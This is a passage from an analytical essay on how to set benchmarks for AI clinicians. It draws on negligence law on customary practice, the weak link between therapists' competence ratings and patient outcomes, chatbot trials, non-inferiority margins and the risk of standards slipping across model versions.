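The share of recommended care that patients receive also leaves out harm. McGlynn and colleagues found that patients received unneeded and potentially harmful care on 11.3% of the occasions when an indicator tested for it. People who get no care avoid such harm. If an AI tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion, he may not call the ambulance he would otherwise have called, so a comparison with no care has to count false reassurance as well as help. A regulator that rejects the average as a standard could instead require what a competent clinician does, which is above the average in some areas but far short of perfect.

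### How courts treat customary practice

Courts have long faced a similar question, because defendants often argue that they did what everyone in their line of work does. The courts' answers differ between countries and have changed over time.

In the leading English case, from 1957, a patient named Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about relaxants at the time, and the hospital won. Under the resulting rule, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it.

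In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest court, added a limit. It allowed judges to reject expert opinion that is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis", but said this would very seldom be right (isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* reproduces the passage). An English court can therefore reject a whole body of professional opinion, but only by showing that the opinion doesn't make sense, not because the judge prefers a different practice.

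The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) shows where the rule now applies. A man with chest pains died the day after leaving hospital, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. The court held that professional opinion decides which treatments are reasonable options, and since responsible doctors supported the cardiologist's view, she had not been negligent. Once the options are settled, however, the doctor must explain each one and its material risks. Under an earlier case, *Montgomery* (2015), a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, whether or not doctors usually mention it. For benchmarks, this suggests that clinicians' habits are some evidence of which treatments are sensible, but that patients need an explanation even if clinicians seldom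 give one. Matching the American clinicians' 18.3% for counselling would therefore not show that an AI counsels patients well.

American courts outside medicine have long been less willing to defer to custom. In March 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their masters' private radios weren't working, so they missed a forecast that would probably have sent them into shelter. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs responsible anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He noted that the trade had no settled custom about radios, so he didn't strictly need to decide whether the tugs would have been liable if no tugs had carried them. Even so, lawyers treat the case as the classic statement that common practice is evidence of reasonable care but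 doesn't settle the matter.

For much of the twentieth century, courts made an exception for doctors and let them set their own legal standard. Peters explains that courts justified this on the grounds that jurors couldn't judge medical questions and that doctors could be relied on to put patients before profit. The first reason may apply to AI clinicians too. The second applies much less well to a company that sells an AI clinician, because the company's position is closer to that of the tugs' owner.

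Peters thinks the exception that lets custom set the standard of care was a mistake even for doctors. He notes that nearly half of physicians don't follow practice guidelines, and that patients get different treatment from one town to the next for no clear reason. He adds that witnesses seldom know what most doctors do, and that proving a custom might take a national survey. A large set of scored recordings would supply much of this missing evidence, but it wouldn't show that common practice is good practice. Peters quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that measuring what practitioners do and making that the standard could easily establish an inappropriate practice as the correct one.

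In 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, approved a new summary of malpractice law, the Restatement. It defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar ..." in similar circumstances (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives' *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). A comment on the rule, which Peters quotes, accepts that prevailing practice can fall short of what professionals themselves consider competent, and that following it is then no defence. The standard is therefore what doctors know they should do, the "know" side of the know-do gap. If half of doctors fail to ask depressed patients about suicide, but nearly all agree that a competent doctor asks, those who don't ask fall short of the standard.

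The Restatement also lists the resources available in a particular place among the relevant circumstances, which leaves some room for the argument about the care patients can actually get. It does not go nearly as far as *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington State court found an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, even though eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40 and the risk at that age was about one in 25,000. Healthcare Perspectives reports that the Restatement treats *Helling* as an anomaly.

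| Legal rule | When common practice protects a defendant | When a court can find fault anyway |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* (England) | A responsible body of doctors accepts the practice | Their reasoning does not stand up, which is rare |
| *Montgomery* (UK), on explaining risks | Common practice does not decide the matter | The doctor left out a risk that a reasonable patient would care about |
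| *The T.J. Hooper* (US, general) | Often, because it is evidence of reasonable care | The precaution was clearly worth taking |
| Older US rule for doctors | Nearly always | Almost never |
| Restatement (US, 2024) | Other doctors regard the practice as competent | Doctors themselves regard the usual practice as deficient |

American courts are still divided. The Restatement is not binding, though the US Supreme Court has already cited it in a case about talk therapy, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts* page. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in JAMA, predicts that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Peters estimates that nearly half the states have dropped the custom rule. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) says that model jury instructions use a reasonable-provider standard in every US jurisdiction, but its list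 includes New Jersey, where jurors still have to compare a doctor with "the average physician", according to Healthcare Perspectives.

None of these rules supports judging an AI by its average score. Courts look at one decision about one patient, and a doctor can't defend a negligent decision by showing that the previous 999 were good. English law also accepts practice supported by a respected minority of doctors, so an AI could choose a treatment that only a few good specialists use and still meet the legal standard. A benchmark that measures agreement with the treating clinician would count this as an error if the clinician had chosen differently. New tools can also raise the standard for doctors. If an AI reliably caught a dangerous sign that doctors often miss, and clinics could get it cheaply, a patient's lawyer might one day argue that the clinic should have had it, just as the tug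 should have had a radio.

### Choosing among the standards

A benchmark designer who wants a pass mark has five main candidates.

| Standard | How to set it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average clinician | Score a sample of ordinary sessions | Includes whatever most clinicians neglect |
| Good clinician | Take the upper part of the human scores, or give clinicians more time | Someone has to decide who counts as good |
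| Guideline | Check the session against written recommendations | Misses the patient's circumstances |
| Expert panel | Ask specialists whether each session is acceptable | Specialists disagree and share blind spots |
| Best achievable | Use the top of the scale | No one may reach it |

The average clinician is the easiest standard to measure, but it is also the one most easily misused, because its level depends on the sample. A good clinician is a more demanding standard, but even a score in the upper part of the human range can be too low. If scores in the Goldberg sample follow a bell curve, the top quarter of sessions starts at about 38.5 points, below the conventional cutoff of 40.

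Guidelines contain a lot of opinion, though they seem more objective than the alternatives. *Clinical indicators for common paediatric conditions* describes how 61 experts reviewed indicators, drawn from 121 guidelines, for the CareTrack study of children. About three quarters of the final items relied on consensus, the weaker kind of support, and 92% concerned care that clinicians might fail to give. Scoring against such a list penalises omissions much more than unnecessary care, so it favours an AI that recommends everything. Stewart and Peck add that some guidelines contradict each other and that their sponsors may have conflicts of interest. They cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organisations.

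According to Healthcare Perspectives, the Restatement lets a doctor use compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence of good care, but doesn't let a patient use a departure from one to prove negligence. Stewart and Peck consider this unfair to patients. The rule about departures still makes sense for a benchmark. A reviewer should look for a good reason why a doctor departed from a guideline before taking off points, because a doctor who didn't raise a diabetes dose may have decided against it after asking about the patient's insurance.

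An expert panel can make that kind of judgement, and it comes closest to the Restatement's definition of competence. But panel members often disagree, as the K Health adjudicators did, and a panel of surgeons in the era of the radical mastectomy would have approved of the operation. Asking the panel for its reasons and checking them against research would help with both problems, and is roughly what an English judge does under *Bolitho*.

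Recordings can help set a pass mark even if their average score isn't used as one. A designer could ask specialists to listen to 50 recorded sessions and judge whether each was competent, without seeing the rubric scores. Borderline regression would then give the rubric score that corresponds to a barely competent session. If that score were well above the average, as the CTRS results suggest it might be, the designer would have evidence that ordinary practice is too low a standard. With three specialists listening to each hour-long session, this would take 150 hours of listening.

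The right choice also depends on what the AI will do. If a service would have nothing to offer patients without the AI, whatever care they could otherwise get is a fair comparison, as long as the evaluators count the harm from bad advice. A hospital that wants to replace clinicians should require the AI to do better than their average, and should check this separately for each condition and group of patients. For a few errors, such as ignoring a patient who hints at suicide, clinicians' error rate should not set the limit. If recordings showed that clinicians miss a third of such hints, the hospital should not accept that rate from a model, and would have a reason to retrain its clinicians.

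## Whether better scores mean better results for patients

A pass mark for consultations is useful only if patients do better when their clinician scores above it. Psychotherapy researchers have tested this for decades by rating recorded sessions, measuring how much patients' symptoms change, and correlating the two. The correlations are weak, so a good score is much weaker evidence that an AI clinician helps patients than a trial that tracks their outcomes.

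### Skilled sessions and recovery

Researchers divide fidelity into adherence, which is how far the therapist uses the prescribed techniques, and competence, which is how skilfully they use them. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies and found that outcome had a correlation of 0.02 with adherence and 0.07 with competence. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

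Later results for competence are more mixed. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies and also summarised a 2014 meta-analysis of CBT by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the share of patients with a therapist in the more competent half who would improve more than the typical patient. That share would be 50% if competence and improvement were unrelated.

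| Studies pooled | Competence and outcome | Patients of the more competent half who beat the typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult therapies, 2010 | 0.07, not significant | 52% |
| CBT, 2014, all outcomes | 0.24 | 58% |
| CBT, 2014, depression only | 0.38 | 62% |
| Adult therapies, 2022, ignoring who treated whom | 0.17 | 55% |
| Adult therapies, 2022, allowing for who treated whom | 0.03, not significant | 51% |

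The last two rows differ in whether the original researchers accounted for patients sharing a therapist. Such patients also share that therapist's warmth, experience and other traits, and ignoring this can make the effects of those traits look like effects of competence. But only seven studies, with 517 patients, accounted for it. Their margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so their data are also consistent with a true correlation of 0.17.

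Power and colleagues found no significant link between adherence and outcomes. They did find one for "integrity", a combined measure that also covers whether the therapist drifts into another kind of therapy, but that result rests on seven samples, and the original studies defined integrity inconsistently. In child and adolescent therapy, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a significant but small correlation of about 0.10 for adherence. The link may also depend on the kind of treatment. Power and colleagues found that competence had its strongest link with outcomes in cognitive therapy and a negative one in treatment for addiction, a common use of motivational interviewing.

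### Why the correlations may be too low

Competence could matter more than these figures suggest, partly because the therapists in these studies are often similarly competent. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so few poor ones remain. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist's average score was above the minimum for adequate competence. If the true correlation between competence and outcomes is 0.30 across all clinicians, and the therapists in a trial vary only half as much in competence, the correlation in the trial will be about 0.16.

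Rating errors shrink the correlation further. If raters agree at only 0.42, as Roth and colleagues' experienced tutors did, the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of 0.42, which reduces 0.16 to about 0.10. Raters in the studies that Power and colleagues pooled heard only 32% of the sessions on average, and the same therapist can do well one week and badly the next. A real correlation of 0.30 could therefore appear as the 0.07 to 0.17 in the table. This calculation shows that a useful link is possible, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

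Therapists also adapt to their patients, which Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko call responsiveness in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*. They argue that this may make research untrustworthy if it assumes a straight-line relation between what therapists do and how patients fare. In an invented example, an easy patient would improve by 10 points with ordinary conversation and a difficult one by 2, and a structured exercise would add 3 points for either. A sensible therapist uses the exercise only with the difficult patient, who improves by 5 points, while the easy patient improves by 10 without it. The patient who got more technique improved less, although the technique helped. *Treatment adherence*, a study of psychodynamic therapy, found that therapists who varied their use of technique more from patient to patient tended to have better results across their caseload, which fits this account.

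Cooperative patients can make the link between ratings and recovery look stronger than it is, because they make a therapist look skilful and may also recover faster. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, avoided this by scoring 29 therapists at two Stockholm clinics on a role-play with a standardised patient. About three quarters of the therapists passed the threshold for competence. The therapists' real patients improved a great deal, but neither competence nor adherence predicted which patients improved more. With 85 patients, though, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or higher.

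Very high and very low competence scores may predict patient outcomes better than scores in the middle. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no linear effect of competence, but in which the most competent tenth of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. If that holds generally, a rating scale can help identify very poor clinicians, but a difference of a few points between two ordinary clinicians means little.

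### What a higher score is worth

These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much a lead over the human baseline would improve patients' outcomes. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot scored 38.1 on the CTRS, about 0.64 standard deviations above the community clinicians' average of 31. With a correlation of 0.17, the expected gain in patients' outcomes is 0.17 × 0.64, or about 0.11 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.03, it is about 0.02, and few patients would notice a gain of either size.

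Even this estimate is generous, because it treats the correlation as cause and effect and assumes that the relation found among human therapists also holds for software. Among humans, a high score usually comes with other things that could help patients, such as long training or remembering what the patient said a month ago. An AI can get the score without them, especially if its developers train it on the rating scale. When Huang and colleagues did that with a small model in *TherapyGym*, practitioners' ratings rose by the equivalent of about 28 points on the full CTRS, compared with the community clinicians' gain of 19 points after six months of training. But the clinicians had learned a method over months with real clients, while the model had learned to score well with a judge in ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, so no one knows whether it would help anybody recover.

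Because scores are only weakly linked to patient outcomes, a low score is also limited evidence against an AI. A chatbot that scores five points below human therapists may get the same results. Low scores on safety items still matter, because missing a sign of suicide risk can be disastrous for one patient without changing the average symptom score.

In general medicine, some rubric items have better support. If a doctor prescribes a drug to prevent clots after a stroke, trials of the drug give reason to expect a benefit, largely regardless of who the prescriber is. Ratings of communication and empathy have no such backing. They need checking against what happens later, such as whether patients take the drug, come back or complain. Expert ratings of an AI's plans can't replace that check. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists judged AMIE's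 management reasoning to be non-inferior to that of 21 primary care physicians across 100 simulated cases. Each case ran over several visits, but the study couldn't measure health outcomes such as lower blood pressure because the patients weren't real.

### Trials that follow patients

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapist, a chatbot called Therabot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. Those who got Therabot improved significantly. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users trusted and communicated with it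 to a degree comparable with a human professional.

The trial compared Therabot with being on a waiting list. That comparison is relevant to the many people who have no therapist, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and the attention and hope that come with any treatment may account for part of the difference. The trial had no human therapists, so its comparison with a professional concerns how users felt about Therabot, not how much they recovered.

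Pooled results are less encouraging. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Generative AI reduced depressive symptoms by a small 0.21 standard deviations, and a stricter statistical method widened the margin of error to include zero. The reduction in anxiety was not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients beyond three months. The chatbots showed more empathy than older rule-based programs, but users did not form a stronger working relationship with them than with the other conversational programs used for comparison. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a year-long study of new and expectant mothers in which access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression. These averages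 mix models of different ages and designs, so they don't rule out that a particular recent system works.

Trials that compare AI with human care are rarer. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took a nine-week internet CBT course and one waited. Four groups received weekly written feedback on their homework, from an AI or from one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the rest. Scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with therapists' feedback. Neither who wrote the feedback nor who participants were told wrote it made a measurable difference, although about three quarters of participants had expected more from a human. A psychologist checked every AI message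 before it was sent but never needed to change one.

An earlier Chinese trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used a much weaker model, GPT-3.5. It gave 90 young adults eight hours of typed CBT from the chatbot, eight hours from trained student counsellors, or no therapy. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the counsellors' clients improved by 3.6 points and the chatbot's by 1.9. In the main analysis, neither group did significantly better than the people who got no therapy. The researchers had told everyone that their therapist was an AI, and some of the counsellors' replies became mechanical as they tried to sound like one, so the counsellors were not working at their best.

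AI has done well in treating some physical conditions. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* lists a 2023 trial in which 32 adults with type 2 diabetes had their insulin adjusted by either a conversational AI or clinicians providing usual care. The AI's patients reached the best dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the others, and 81% had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25%. The trial was very small and the task narrow, but it measured patients' health directly, without anyone having to rate a conversation.

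In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and Included Health, an American healthcare provider, would compare conversational AI with standard practice among patients recruited across the United States. The study, which may become the largest test of conversational AI in ordinary medical care, was awaiting ethics approval at the time and had apparently not reported results by early December.

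### How non-inferiority works

Many developers want to show that an AI is as good as a clinician, rather than better. No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty, so researchers set a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept, and test whether the data rule out anything worse.

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani, Abusamaan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of coaching in 368 adults at risk of diabetes. About half were referred to an app that coached them with no human involvement, and the rest to human coaches working remotely. The researchers set the margin for judging the AI no worse than human coaches at 15 percentage points. After a year, 58 of 183 people in the AI group (31.7%) had met targets for weight, activity or blood sugar,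 compared with 59 of 185 in the human group (31.9%), a difference of 0.2 points.

The true gap could be larger than the observed one, so the researchers calculated a confidence limit. With groups of this size, the limit is −8.2, which is 8 points below the observed difference. The data are hard to reconcile with an AI more than 8.2 points worse than the coaches. The AI passed because −8.2 is within the margin of −15. With only 50 people in each group and the same success rates, the limit would have been about −15.5 and the AI would have failed. It would also have failed with the actual groups if the margin had been 5 points.

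A difference that isn't statistically significant, such as the AI co-clinician's 17-point gap in communication, doesn't meet this test by itself. The Stockholm researchers don't claim equivalence for their two-point gap and plan a larger study to test for it.

The diabetes trial found similar success rates among everyone referred to the app and everyone referred to human coaches, including people who never started. In the AI group, 93% started the programme, against 83% in the human group. If nobody met the targets without starting, the success rate among starters was 34% with the app and 39% with the coaches. People who start with a human coach may be more motivated, so this difference doesn't show that the coaches were better. The app may have matched the coaches partly because it was easier to start, which is an advantage for a health service but is weak evidence about the quality of its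 coaching.

### When parity means something

The human comparator has to improve results in that setting by more than the non-inferiority margin. Suppose 18% of the people in the diabetes trial would have met the targets with no programme at all. Human coaching then added about 14 points. An app that did nothing would be 14 points worse than the coaches, which is inside the margin of 15, so it would count as non-inferior in a large enough trial. The real result was better, because a loss of 8.2 points would still leave nearly 6 of the 14. But the trial had no untreated group, so this argument depends on earlier evidence that such programmes work. A physician who commented on the trial for PREVENTION+, a McMaster University service, made the separate objection that new weight-loss drugs would probably work better than either programme.

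The student counsellors in the Chinese trial did not clearly do better than no treatment, so even a perfect match with them would not have been evidence that a chatbot helped anyone.

The comparison must also be able to reveal a difference if there is one. Patients who skip sessions or fill in forms at random can make a good treatment look useless in most trials, but in a non-inferiority trial they can make a bad treatment look as good as the one it is compared with. Including a group that should do worse helps check for this problem. The Stockholm study had two such groups, the waiting list and the people who took the course without feedback, but the university's account doesn't give scores for either. If people without feedback had also reached about 27, the similar scores for AI and human feedback would show only that feedback adds little to the course.

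No one knows whether the clients in the 1,264 CTRS sessions got better, so an AI that matches the clinicians' average score of 19.88 before training may have matched therapy that did little good. The scoring may also fail to separate good sessions from bad, as happened with the positivity questionnaire in ClientCAST.

Designers can partly fix the second problem by adding sessions known to be poor and checking that they score lower. Fixing the first requires data on patient outcomes. One option is to take the baseline from sessions recorded in a trial where the therapy beat a control group, so that matching those sessions means matching care that worked. Given the correlations above, a similar score still wouldn't guarantee a similar result.

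### Losing ground one version at a time

Developers replace models often, and it's cheaper to compare a new version with the old one than with clinicians. Even if each comparison is sound, the standard can fall over successive versions. Suppose half of patients treated by human therapists recover, as do 30% of people on a waiting list. A regulator accepts a new system if its recovery rate is no more than 10 percentage points below that of the system it replaces.

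| System | Compared with | Patients who recover | Loss in this step | Total loss against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Human therapists | 45% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Version 2 | Version 1 | 40% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Version 3 | Version 2 | 35% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Version 4 | Version 3 | 30% | 5 points | 20 points |

With about 1,200 patients in each group, every version has roughly an 80% or better chance of passing its own test, yet version 4 is no better than a waiting list. This could happen without the developer intending it, if each new version is cheaper to run or more pleasant to use but slightly less effective.

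The remedy is to compare every version with the original human therapists, or at least to subtract the losses already accepted from the margin. Recordings help because they don't change. A designer can have the same judge score the same human sessions beside each new version, which would expose a slow decline in ratings that version-to-version tests miss. It would not expose a decline in recovery that leaves the ratings unchanged, so a service would still need to follow some of its patients and occasionally assign some at random to a human clinician.
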